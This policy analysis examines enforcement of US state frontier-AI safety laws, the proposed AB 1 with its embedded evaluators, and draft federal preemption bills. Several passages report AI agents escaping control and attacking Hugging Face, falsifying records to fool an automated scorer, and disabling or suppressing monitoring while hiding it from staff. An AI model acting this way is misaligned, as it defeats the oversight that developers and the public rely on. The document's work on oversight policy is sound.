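On 10 November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published the fullest advice for officials. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that California's early decisions about SB 53 will shape how it manages AI risks for years, and that other governments face many of the same questions. They single out which companies the rules should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort information about incidents.

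After finishing their work on the report, several contributors moved to organizations with a direct interest in its conclusions. Michael Chen, one of the writers, now works at Cal OES, where the report's advice can be put into practice unusually directly. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also helped lead California's expert group in 2025, has joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, a member of the advisory group, has joined OpenAI.

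The statutes fix the computation and revenue thresholds that determine which companies are covered, so officials mostly handle borderline cases, such as a company that is unsure how to count the computation from later training. New York's registration will produce a list of the companies that consider themselves large developers. California has no registration for developers, so officials there must find other ways to identify companies missing from the portal. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53, the Department of Technology can advise the Legislature to change outdated thresholds but can't change them itself.

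Officials and auditors can check a precise commitment in a developer's framework much more easily than a vague one. But a test named in January may be too easy for models released the following autumn, and the developer could keep using it while following its framework to the letter. Singer and colleagues describe a similar dilemma for AI policy in general, in which acting too early can lock in ineffective rules and waiting can leave society exposed.

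A sensible compromise would be to require precise commitments on procedure and let the tests change. In its framework, a developer could commit to outside testing of every flagship model for each catastrophic risk, with a minimum testing period, and leave the choice of test to a document that it updates more often. New York could try to require something like this by rule. Cal OES has no comparable role in approving frameworks, so California's standard will depend more on what the attorney general is willing to challenge.

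Suppose Cal OES has to triage three incident reports that arrive on the same morning. A member of the public writes that a chatbot gave a friend instructions for making a poison. A developer reports that an internal model disabled part of its monitoring and hid this from staff. Another developer sends a routine quarterly summary, which mentions on page nine that a new model can find serious software flaws without help.

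The law requires Cal OES to review the developer's incident report but not the public's report, and the summary is not labeled as an incident. Yet the public's report may describe the most immediate danger, and the summary may be the earliest sign of a problem that will affect many companies. Staff could miss both if they sort messages only by legal category. They would do better to rank messages by how severe the harm could be and how soon it could happen, and to compare reports from different companies for signs of a common cause.

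Officials can sort only the information they receive. Singer and colleagues want California to make sure that government receives enough information about serious incidents, and to strengthen the supply of people who can evaluate models. They say the "trust but verify" approach empowers government bodies to check companies' claims. That overstates what SB 53 currently does. Officials can compare a company's documents with one another and the attorney general can sue, but the law gives no agency the right to test a model.

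## Penalties, enforcement and the first disputes over compliance

A large frontier developer that breaks one of the three state laws risks a lawsuit from the state's attorney general and a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation. California's attorney general has had this power since January 2026, and the attorneys general of New York and Illinois will gain it in January 2027. No fine under California's law, SB 53, appears to have become public, although within weeks of the law taking effect a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking it.

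### Violations and fines

The penalty clauses of all three laws cover the same four failures by a large developer:

- failing to publish a required document or send it to the state, or producing one that does not meet the law's requirements
- making a false or misleading statement that the law forbids
- failing to report a critical safety incident
- failing to comply with its own framework

Illinois adds a fifth violation, failing to have a third party carry out the annual audit. In each state, the size of the fine depends on how severe the violation was.

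| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can sue for these fines | Attorney general only | Attorney general | Attorney general only |
| Maximum for a first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Maximum for each later violation | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |
| Fine for a missing audit | None, because the law requires no audit | None, because the law requires no audit | Yes |
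| Fine for a missing disclosure statement | None, because the law requires no statement | $1,000 a day | $1,000 a day |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |

A company that committed ten violations could owe up to $10 million in California and up to $28 million in either of the other states. The higher figure assumes that a court would treat nine of the ten as "subsequent" even if the attorney general raised them all in one lawsuit, which the statutes leave unclear. The statutes also don't define what counts as one violation. If a company repeats a misleading sentence in a system card, a blog post and a legislative hearing, it may have committed one violation or three.

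These amounts are maximums. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes New York's fines as "starting at $1 million," but the statutory wording is "not to exceed," so the fine for a minor lapse could be much lower.

The laws place some duties on smaller frontier developers, but the penalty clauses apply only to large developers. California's attorney general might still be able to take action against a smaller company under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful business practices. SB 53 leaves remedies under other laws intact, according to the text published by AGORA.

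The penalty clauses authorize only fines. An attorney general who wants a court to halt a release or make a company improve its safeguards would need to find that power in another law. Customers and competitors can't sue for these fines. New York and Illinois state expressly that their acts give private parties no right to sue over violations.

### False and misleading statements

All three laws forbid frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they are following their frameworks. The rule also covers statements outside the documents the laws require, so a company could break it in a sales presentation or an interview.

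The laws make an exception for a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances." Both conditions must be met. Suppose a chief executive tells a conference that her company tested a new model for biological weapons risks before release. If she relied on a signed internal report that later proved wrong, the exception would probably protect the company. If no test had taken place, and she sincerely believed one had but never asked anyone, the company would struggle to show that her statement was reasonable.

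The exception covers only statements. A company that departs from its framework because of an honest misunderstanding has still violated the law, though a court could consider the mistake when judging severity.

The rule is also limited by the statutory definition of catastrophic risk. A false claim that a chatbot is safe for teenagers would fall outside the rule. So might a false claim about protection against hacking, if the company persuaded a court that the hacking was never likely to cause harm on the scale the definition requires.

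### What follows an Illinois audit

Illinois's SB 315 sets no penalty for receiving a bad audit report. If an auditor finds that a developer skipped a test it promised in its framework, the developer must publish the report with any permitted redactions, and the attorney general can sue over the skipped test. The state would still have to prove its case, because the act doesn't make the auditor's finding binding on a court. The act also doesn't require the developer to follow the auditor's recommendations or to stop using the model in the meantime.

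A favorable report does not fully protect a developer from penalties. The auditor decides whether the developer has "substantially complied," but the penalty clause in the Illinois General Assembly's text applies to any developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework." The attorney general could therefore seek a fine for a single deviation listed in an otherwise favorable report.

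Skipping the audit is itself a violation, with a maximum fine of $1 million the first time. Brundage and colleagues estimated that an audit offering moderate assurance would cost at least that much. A developer that cared only about the fine could save money by skipping its first audit, though skipping another could cost it $3 million. A skipped audit would also be hard to hide, because Illinois will publish a list of the large developers that have filed disclosure statements, and anyone can check whether each has posted an audit report.

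The penalty applies less clearly to a sham audit. It covers a developer that fails to have an audit done "as required by" the audit subsection, which also contains the rules on competence, financial independence and access. The attorney general could therefore argue that an audit by a firm in which the developer owns shares does not count. The same argument might work against a developer that withheld so many records that the auditor could not do the job, although the act doesn't list obstruction as a separate violation.

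If an auditor makes a mistake, SB 315 provides no remedy against the auditor. The lead auditor must sign the report to certify the results, but the penalty clause applies only to large developers, and so does the part of the false-statement rule that deals with compliance. The auditor has no state license to lose. General laws on fraud and professional negligence might apply, and the developer could sue for breach of contract, but it has little reason to sue over a mistake in its favor.

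An auditor's failure to notice a breach could help the developer. If the developer had announced that it complied with its framework, and an apparently competent auditor had agreed, it would have good evidence that the statement was reasonable. That defense would fail if the developer's staff knew about the breach. It would also not excuse the breach itself, for which the attorney general could still seek a fine.

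### How large the fines are

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing reported by Fortune. That is about $185 million a day, so a $1 million fine equals about eight minutes of revenue and a $3 million fine about 23 minutes. New York or Illinois would have to prove more than 60 violations at $3 million each to collect one day's revenue. For a company just above the $500 million threshold, a $1 million fine equals about 17 and a half hours of revenue, or 0.2 percent of the annual total.

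The EU can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. Three percent of Anthropic's revenue from that one quarter would be $510 million.

The usual reply is that a company could lose more from publicity about a violation than from the fine. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* mentions lost goodwill among AI users as a risk alongside civil penalties. Business customers' contracts may let them leave a supplier that breaks the law. People suing over an injury could use a proven breach of the company's safety framework as evidence of negligence, and defending such a case could easily cost more than $1 million.

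This is a good argument against judging the laws by their fines alone. OpenAI, for example, published a technical report on its agents' attack on Hugging Face, although California officials said the incident did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting. But reputational pressure works only if outsiders learn what happened, and the company often controls that information. A developer may keep quiet about an embarrassing failure to protect its reputation. A larger fine for concealment would encourage disclosure, provided the state had some chance of detecting the concealment.

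### The Midas Project's complaint

The first public accusation under SB 53 concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. OpenAI treated it as its first model with "High" cybersecurity capability under the Preparedness Framework, the company's document on catastrophic risks. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' safety promises, argued that this rating committed OpenAI to safeguards against misalignment. Such safeguards are meant to stop a model from acting against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving staff or sabotaging research. OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards, and the group said that this broke the framework and therefore the law.

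OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require the extra safeguards only when a model combined high cybersecurity capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to pursue a goal over a long period without supervision. The company said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in indirect tests, called proxy evaluations, and that its internal experts agreed. It told Fortune it was confident that it had complied with SB 53.

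The Midas Project doubted that OpenAI could rule out long-range autonomy on that evidence. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that supported SB 53, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The attorney general does not appear to have announced any action over the release.

The dispute is over what the framework promised and whether the model had long-range autonomy. A court could settle the first question by reading the framework. If it preferred the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI's sincere belief in its own reading would not be a defense, because the good-faith exception covers only statements. To settle the second question, the court would need technical evidence, most of which belongs to OpenAI.

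An auditor conducting an annual audit of the kind Illinois requires could have checked whether OpenAI's staff had adopted the narrower reading before the release or only when they needed it, and whether the proxy evaluations took place as described. But the auditor would probably not have reported until long after the model went on sale, and the Illinois act does not require auditors to repeat the tests.

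### Whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face does not clearly meet SB 53's definition of an incident, though it at first seems to be what an incident-reporting law is for. Hugging Face said that OpenAI's agents accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

Two of the four kinds of critical safety incident require death or bodily injury, and nobody has reported any. A third is harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk," which most naturally means that the catastrophe has happened. Someone could argue that the risk materialized as soon as the agents escaped control and launched a cyberattack, but that reading fits poorly with a definition based on very large harm.

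The remaining category, a model's deception of its developer, is the strongest basis for a duty to report. It excludes behavior in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior," but the exclusion may not apply because OpenAI was testing whether its agents could exploit software flaws, not whether they would deceive the company. The category also requires increased catastrophic risk, and the scale and coordination of the attack are some evidence of that.

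The main difficulty is how to interpret the word "deceptive". Some agents falsified parts of their records, apparently to deceive the automated scorer and only rarely to deceive people. The case for reporting the attack is reasonable if the scorer counts as part of OpenAI's monitoring, but weak if the law means deceiving the company's staff. California officials' view that the attack fell below the threshold is therefore defensible, but no court has tested it.

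A later discovery looks closer to meeting the definition. In October, OpenAI said that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Whether that required an incident report would depend on how the agents did it and how much danger it revealed. Outsiders can't easily find out whether OpenAI filed one, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records requests.

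A company cannot be fined for failing to report an event that falls outside the definition. Legislators could remove much of the doubt about which events count by including serious loss of control even when nobody is hurt, as AB 1 proposes.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. The suit is the most serious enforcement action so far against a frontier developer over the safety of its testing, but it does not straightforwardly enforce SB 53. The caption of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older laws, the Unfair Competition Law and a Civil Code section on public nuisance, which means interference with rights that many people share.

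The state could still use a breach of SB 53 to show that a practice was unlawful, because the Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful" practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones. But Bonta is seeking the Unfair Competition Law's penalty of $2,500 per violation for each defendant, as Xinhua reports, rather than SB 53's $1 million.

The state's central claim is that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). According to the complaint, OpenAI removed safeguards from experimental models it knew were dangerous and tested them in an environment with exploitable flaws. It allegedly ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only days later, from Hugging Face. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it strictly controlled and constantly oversaw such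 tests.

Two of these allegations, that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and that it failed to follow its own internal policies, closely resemble violations of SB 53. Bonta hasn't publicly explained why he built the case on other laws, but there are plausible reasons. Under SB 53 he would have to connect the statements to catastrophic risk or to OpenAI's framework, and the internal policies might not be part of that framework. SB 53 would also let him seek only fines, whereas he wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them.

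The fines in the suit could be small. If a court counted each of 80 loss-of-control incidents as one violation by both defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the total would be $400,000. The total would be much higher if the court counted every customer OpenAI misled. Court orders matter more because a judge could require stronger isolation or monitoring before OpenAI runs similar tests again.

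Public nuisance is the less familiar claim in the case. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) summarizes the attorney general's argument that the public shouldn't have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. OpenAI could answer that an attack on one platform did not interfere with a right shared by the public. To counter that objection, the complaint describes other incidents, including attacks on informational websites and on foreign government databases that hold health information.

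OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Boone reports that he also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published, its stronger safeguards and its cooperation with the attorney general. The objection to being singled out is partly fair, because models from other companies also broke into outside systems during tests in 2026. It is a weaker answer to the claim that OpenAI misled people, which depends on what OpenAI itself said and did.

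According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office during the investigation that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. If both figures are right and count the same kind of event, the public knew of at most a third of them. The other incidents may not have met SB 53's definition, so OpenAI may not have broken any reporting rule by keeping them private.

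Bonta's office served a subpoena on 30 September. According to the complaint, OpenAI responded mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. The court has not ruled on the allegations, but the dispute suggests that even an attorney general with subpoena power can struggle to get internal records without knowing what to ask for.

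### What whistleblowers can add

An employee can tell the state which records to request. Suppose a developer's framework requires a hacking test before release, and its transparency report lists the test, but staff ran it three days after release. The report would not reveal the delay. A safety researcher who knew about it could give the attorney general the name of the test, the date and the location of the records, and an investigator could then demand those records.

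California and Illinois protect *covered employees*, those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or use a contract to prevent such reports. Employees are protected if they have reasonable cause to believe the information, even if it turns out to be wrong.

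Whistleblower protection depends on whom the employee tells. Both states cover reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. Illinois also covers reports to its emergency management agency. Neither frontier AI law protects a covered employee who reports directly to a journalist.

Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with officers and directors each quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director, the company does not have to share it with that person. The quarterly sharing could alert the board to a problem before it becomes a violation, though staff on a small safety team may doubt that they would stay anonymous for long.

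California gives employees stronger remedies than Illinois does. A covered employee who suffers retaliation for making a report can sue and may recover attorney's fees. Once the employee shows that the report probably contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. A court can also grant temporary protection while the case continues. The Illinois act's whistleblower section has none of these provisions, and the act's penalty clause doesn't list retaliation as a violation.

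Illinois does more than California to protect employees outside the safety team. It amended its general Whistleblower Act to protect any employee who discloses a violation of SB 315 in good faith. That act already protects employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if no one has broken a law. In California, an engineer who isn't a covered employee has to rely on an existing section of the Labor Code, which mainly protects reports of illegal conduct. That engineer may not be protected when reporting a dangerous model if the company has followed its own weak framework.

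The New York State Legislature's text has no whistleblower section, so employees there depend on the state's general labor law. The Illinois act has a smaller problem: it exempts whistleblowers' reports from public-records requests, but it cites Section 30 for the whistleblower protections, which are in Section 20. A court would probably recognize the mistake, but employees might still doubt that their reports would stay confidential.

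Whistleblowers cannot replace auditors. They come forward only when something troubles them enough, and a company may have none because it is safe or because its employees are afraid to speak. But the two work well together, because an employee can reveal that a test is missing from the records an auditor received, and the auditor can then establish whether the omission was an isolated mistake.

### New York City's hiring-tool audits

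No state has yet enforced an audit requirement for frontier AI, but New York City has required audits of AI hiring tools since 2023. Local Law 144 bars employers from screening candidates with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day can count as a separate violation.

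Few employers published audit reports or notices to job candidates. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

The study does not show that the other 373 employers broke the law. Some may not have used automated tools, and the law applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment. Employers largely decide for themselves whether their tools qualify. The researchers called the result "null compliance" because an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer is exempt or violating the law.

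The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, examined the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints and had received only two about hiring tools in two years. Operators at the city's 311 help line sent 75 percent of the auditors' test calls to the wrong place. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

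Illinois should avoid the worst of this. Only a handful of companies will need a frontier AI audit, and the revenue and computing thresholds leave them much less room to decide that the law doesn't apply. The state will have their names, and the attorney general should receive a copy of every audit report, so officials could quickly find out if an audit was missing.

Finding a poor audit will be harder, and the comptroller's review is more worrying on this point. City officials and state auditors looked at the same 32 companies and reached very different conclusions about public documents that were fairly simple to check. Illinois officials will have to judge redacted reports on much more technical subjects. If they wait for complaints, they will depend on people inside the companies, because the public can see that a developer has posted an audit but not whether the auditor looked carefully.

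## Proposals for continuous outside assessment and for a federal system

Officials may receive an Illinois audit report a year or more after the events it describes, normally with redactions. Proposals from California in late 2026, which have not become law, would have outsiders examine a developer's work continuously, starting during a model's training. Two representatives in Congress have drafted a national system of licensed assessors that would displace much of what the states have enacted, but it is not law either.

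### California's November report

California released *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* on 18 November 2026 in response to Governor Newsom's September order. The report recommends that the state set baseline safety standards, which companies now largely write for themselves. It also recommends requiring companies to undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Under other recommendations, the state could order emergency shutdowns and cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design more powerful successors.

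The recommendations are not binding, but Johnson (2026) reports in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* that the governor has promoted them as a blueprint for state legislation.

A state baseline would address the main weakness of the Illinois audit, which is that a developer can write a vague framework and then comply with it. If the state required certain biological weapons tests before every major release, a promise of "appropriate" testing would not be enough. But California would have to write the baseline in a field without settled standards, and companies might treat a weak baseline as all the state expects of them.

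Outside evaluators could learn things by testing a model during training that they can't learn from the finished model. OpenAI traced part of the Hugging Face attack to training that had accidentally rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings. An evaluator who saw the agents only after training might have found the behavior but would have struggled to find its cause. Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training, so an evaluator could run the same test on each copy and see roughly when a dangerous ability appeared. That would require regular access to unreleased models, which American developers now grant or refuse as they like.

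### What AB 1 would change

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act, on 7 December 2026, the first day of California's new legislative session. The bill would amend and rename SB 53. Its sponsors are Attorney General Rob Bonta and the advocacy groups Encode AI and Secure AI Project, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). The speaker of the Assembly is a co-author, which should help the bill's chances.

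Most of the terms below come from *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, 2026). The computing threshold comes from Mowshowitz, who strongly supports the bill but expects legislators to fix some technical problems in it.

| | SB 53 (law) | AB 1 (bill) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
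| Who has the strictest duties | Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 24 hours |
| Deadline when lives are at imminent risk | 24 hours | One hour |
| Risk assessment before internal use | Depends on the developer's own framework | Compulsory |
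| Outside assessment | The developer discloses any it uses | The state assigns embedded evaluators to large developers |
| Emergency orders | None | Cal OES could issue them |

The new computing threshold matches the EU's, but the change from revenue to spending may matter more. A start-up that raised $2 billion and spent it on training before selling anything would escape SB 53's duties for large developers but would have to meet them under AB 1. Spending is the better measure because an unreleased model can be dangerous even if its developer has no customers. However, it is easier to dispute, since a company has some freedom in deciding which costs count as frontier research.

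The duty to assess a model before internal use would close a gap in SB 53 by making developers look for catastrophic risks before their own engineers start relying on the model.

AB 1 would also widen the definition of a critical safety incident to cover the loss-of-control incidents of summer 2026. A report due within 24 hours could only outline an event like the Hugging Face attack, so officials would need follow-up reports. If the 24 hours start at discovery, a developer with poor monitoring would have more time after an incident to report it than one that notices the problem at once.

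### How embedded evaluators might work

An *embedded evaluator* is an outside assessor who works continuously inside a developer. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) calls these evaluators auditors, but Bauer-Kahan told Newsweek that she wants models "independently evaluated at every step," which suggests that the evaluators would test models as well as check compliance.

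Because the state would assign the evaluators, a developer could not simply replace a critical one with a friendlier one, which Illinois allows. Assignment was also one of several reforms that together made pollution auditors in Gujarat more honest.

The official summary of AB 1 does not describe the evaluators' pay, access or legal protection, or who would receive their findings. These terms will largely determine how much independence the state gains by assigning the evaluators. The bill has a separate section on the logistics of embedding evaluators, and legislators may amend the bill several times before a vote.

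Payment is the easiest part to get right, because the state could pay evaluators from a fee on large developers. If developers paid evaluators directly, a company could still put pressure on a critical evaluator by disputing its invoices or hours.

Rules on access need more careful drafting, because an evaluator can work in a developer's office and still see very little. The Hugging Face investigators, for example, could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. To see more, an embedded evaluator would need the right to question staff, search logs and test unreleased models.

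Evaluators would also need protection if they reported problems. SB 53 protects certain employees of a developer, but probably not an evaluator whom the state assigns to the company. AB 1 would strengthen whistleblower protections, but evaluators, unlike employees, also face the risk that the developer will complain until the state reassigns them. A rule that the state may reassign evaluators only for stated reasons would help.

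An evaluator who finds something urgent should be able to report it directly to Cal OES. The bill would let Cal OES issue emergency orders, including orders to suspend a model's training, use or release, but the agency has few other ways to learn quickly that an order is needed. If evaluators had to send drafts to the developer first, the developer could delay or soften the warning.

The best argument against embedding is capture, meaning that evaluators who spend every day with a developer's staff may come to think like them. They will make friends, adopt the company's view of which risks are realistic, and perhaps hope for a job there that pays far more than the state does. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at American nuclear plants and, for this reason, limits how long each may stay at one site. California could set a similar limit and pair evaluators from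 different organizations so that neither gets used to the company alone.

AB 1405's restriction on auditors taking jobs with the companies they audit lasts only until the audit ends. Under a similar rule, an evaluator could spend two years on assignment at a developer and take a job there the week after the assignment ended. A waiting period after the assignment would matter more for continuous assessment than for a yearly audit.

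Developers can also object that each additional person with access to a model's weights gives foreign intelligence services another person to bribe, threaten or hack. The concern is serious because a developer cannot undo the theft of its weights. But most evaluations require running a model without copying it, and evaluators could work on the developer's own machines under the same rules as its staff. Examining the model's internals would require closer access and stricter controls. The security risk is therefore a better reason to restrict what evaluators can copy or remove than to exclude them.

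Continuous or multi-year auditing would also cost several million dollars a year, according to Brundage and colleagues. At $5 million, that would be 5 percent of the research budget of a company just over AB 1's spending threshold, and a negligible share for the largest developers. Finding auditors may be a bigger obstacle than the cost.

### One model under a yearly audit and under AB 1

Suppose a developer finishes training a model in March and lets its own engineers use it from April. In May the developer loses control of several copies during a test, though nobody is hurt. It releases the model in July.

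Illinois's rules don't require any outsider to be involved in this. The May incident probably falls outside the current definition of a critical safety incident, because it caused no injury. The transparency report in July can list "none" for outside evaluators. An auditor chosen by the developer may arrive the following January, compare the records with the framework and report in the spring. If the company committed in its framework to a safety review before internal use and skipped it, the auditor should find out. Without that commitment, the auditor may have nothing to report, and the logs from May may no longer exist.

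Under AB 1, the developer would have to assess the model before April, with a state-assigned evaluator already in place. The developer would have to report the May incident within 24 hours. The evaluator could ask for the logs that week if the final bill gives evaluators that right. During its investigation, Cal OES could order the developer to stop using the model. The developer would also have to assess the model's catastrophic risks before the July release.

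A yearly audit has some advantages over embedded evaluation. The auditor works at more of a distance from the staff and must produce a signed report, and the public sees at least a redacted copy. The auditor also reviews a whole year of promises, which an evaluator dealing with this week's test results might not do. A state could use both, and the yearly auditor could check whether the embedded evaluator had missed something.

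A companion bill, Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would require developers to publish independently verified monthly reports on how they divide their computing power between risk mitigation, research and serving customers, according to Newsweek. It would also let Cal OES limit the computing power that developers devote to frontier research. Verifying the reported figures would require access to a company's full computing records, which Brundage and colleagues associate with levels of assurance that they considered impossible in late 2025. Until the figures can be properly verified, they would be a weak basis for a legal limit.

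Mowshowitz thinks bills like these restrict the biggest companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, though he expects critics to complain that the bills protect them from competition. He is mostly right about AB 1, whose strictest duties would not apply to small developers, but a company just over $100 million would find them more burdensome than its largest rivals would.

### The Great American AI Act draft

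Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June 2026. Its frontier AI provisions draw heavily on the three state laws and keep their $500 million revenue threshold for large developers. The draft would require those developers to hire federally licensed independent verification organizations (IVOs), whereas using an IVO is voluntary under California's SB 813.

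Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would license IVOs. An applicant would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit its methods for approval. CAISI would have to revoke an IVO's license if models that the IVO had verified proved inadequately safe. Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets depend on this safeguard, which SB 813 lacks.

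Like an Illinois auditor, an IVO would check whether a developer was following the law and its own framework, but it would also judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough. The developer would have to open its records, systems and staff to the IVO, and the IVO would have to describe any important limits on its access. Its reports would go to CAISI. The IVO could refer violations to the federal attorney general and participating state attorneys general, and would have to do so if it found an imminent catastrophic risk, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

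Under the draft's unusual test, safeguards are acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the likelihood and size of each. Suppose an IVO estimated a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that a model would contribute to an attack killing 10,000 people. The expected loss would be 10 lives a year. If the IVO also expected the model to speed up medical research enough to save 200 lives a year, the model would seem to pass, even if an inexpensive filter could remove most of the danger. Because nobody can estimate either number with much confidence, two honest IVOs could reach opposite conclusions.

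Developers would still choose their own IVO from those with a license, so an IVO would have some reason to please its clients, though the threat of losing its license would discourage leniency. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan explains that IVOs would be immune from claims over losses caused by models they had audited. Immunity might attract firms that would otherwise fear ruinous claims, but it would also remove one reason for them to be careful.

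The requirement would also lapse after three years unless Congress renewed it. Developers would have a year after enactment to hire an IVO and would have to do so again every six months. If they waited for the deadline, there would be time for only four rounds of audits before the requirement lapsed.

The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, while industry critics objected to an "aggressive auditing regime" in Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reports that the White House had been skeptical of any approach that puts strict requirements on companies.

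### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, a revised version of the Great American AI Act's frontier AI provisions, on 23 July. Newsweek reported in December that the full package had still not been formally introduced. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so its sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it.

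The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides outside assessment into two parts. In the first, a *large* developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, would hire a firm each year to audit its compliance with its own framework. This part copies much of the Illinois audit clause but improves the auditor's access, which could include seeing systems and questioning personnel.

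A *very large* developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over the same period, would also need a licensed IVO to assess continuously whether its safeguards were adequate, including for internal use. The IVO would report at least every six months, sending each report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer could dispute a finding but could not have it changed before the government saw it. If the IVO concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the secretary of commerce, who could temporarily restrict the model.

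It is reasonable to require record checks of more companies, because they are cheaper than judging whether a safeguard works and need expertise that is easier to find. But the very large developers would still pick their own IVOs, while AB 1 would not let developers pick their evaluators.

### Which state duties federal law could displace

*Preemption* occurs when federal law displaces state law. The Great American AI Act draft would, for three years, stop states from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. It would not affect general laws, common-law claims or rules about how people use AI after release. In *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the Future of Privacy Forum expects the greatest effect on California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

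How much of each state law the draft would override depends on the meaning of "development," which the draft defines as "acts performed or directed by a developer prior to its deployment." Under the draft's definitions, a model used only by a company's own staff is never deployed, so state rules on internal use seem most likely to be overridden. These include the quarterly summaries required by all three laws and AB 1's duty to assess models before internal use. A state could more easily defend its rules on incidents involving models already on sale. Transparency reports are a borderline case because developers must publish them before or at release.

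The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026). These are catastrophic risk transparency, third-party auditing and verification, and incident reporting. The word "new" could mean that existing laws survive, yet the same summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets. AB 1's embedded evaluators would clearly fall within the barred areas if California enacted them after the Act passed. Its emergency orders might not, in which case California could order a model stopped but would lack the evaluators who could advise it when to do so. The summary mentions no expiry date for this preemption.

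The federal texts would replace many of the state duties, though not always with an equivalent.

| State duty | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a framework | Similar duty | Similar duty, with federal minimum requirements |
| Send summaries of risk from internal use | A channel for reports, with no fixed schedule | Every three months, or on an agreed schedule |
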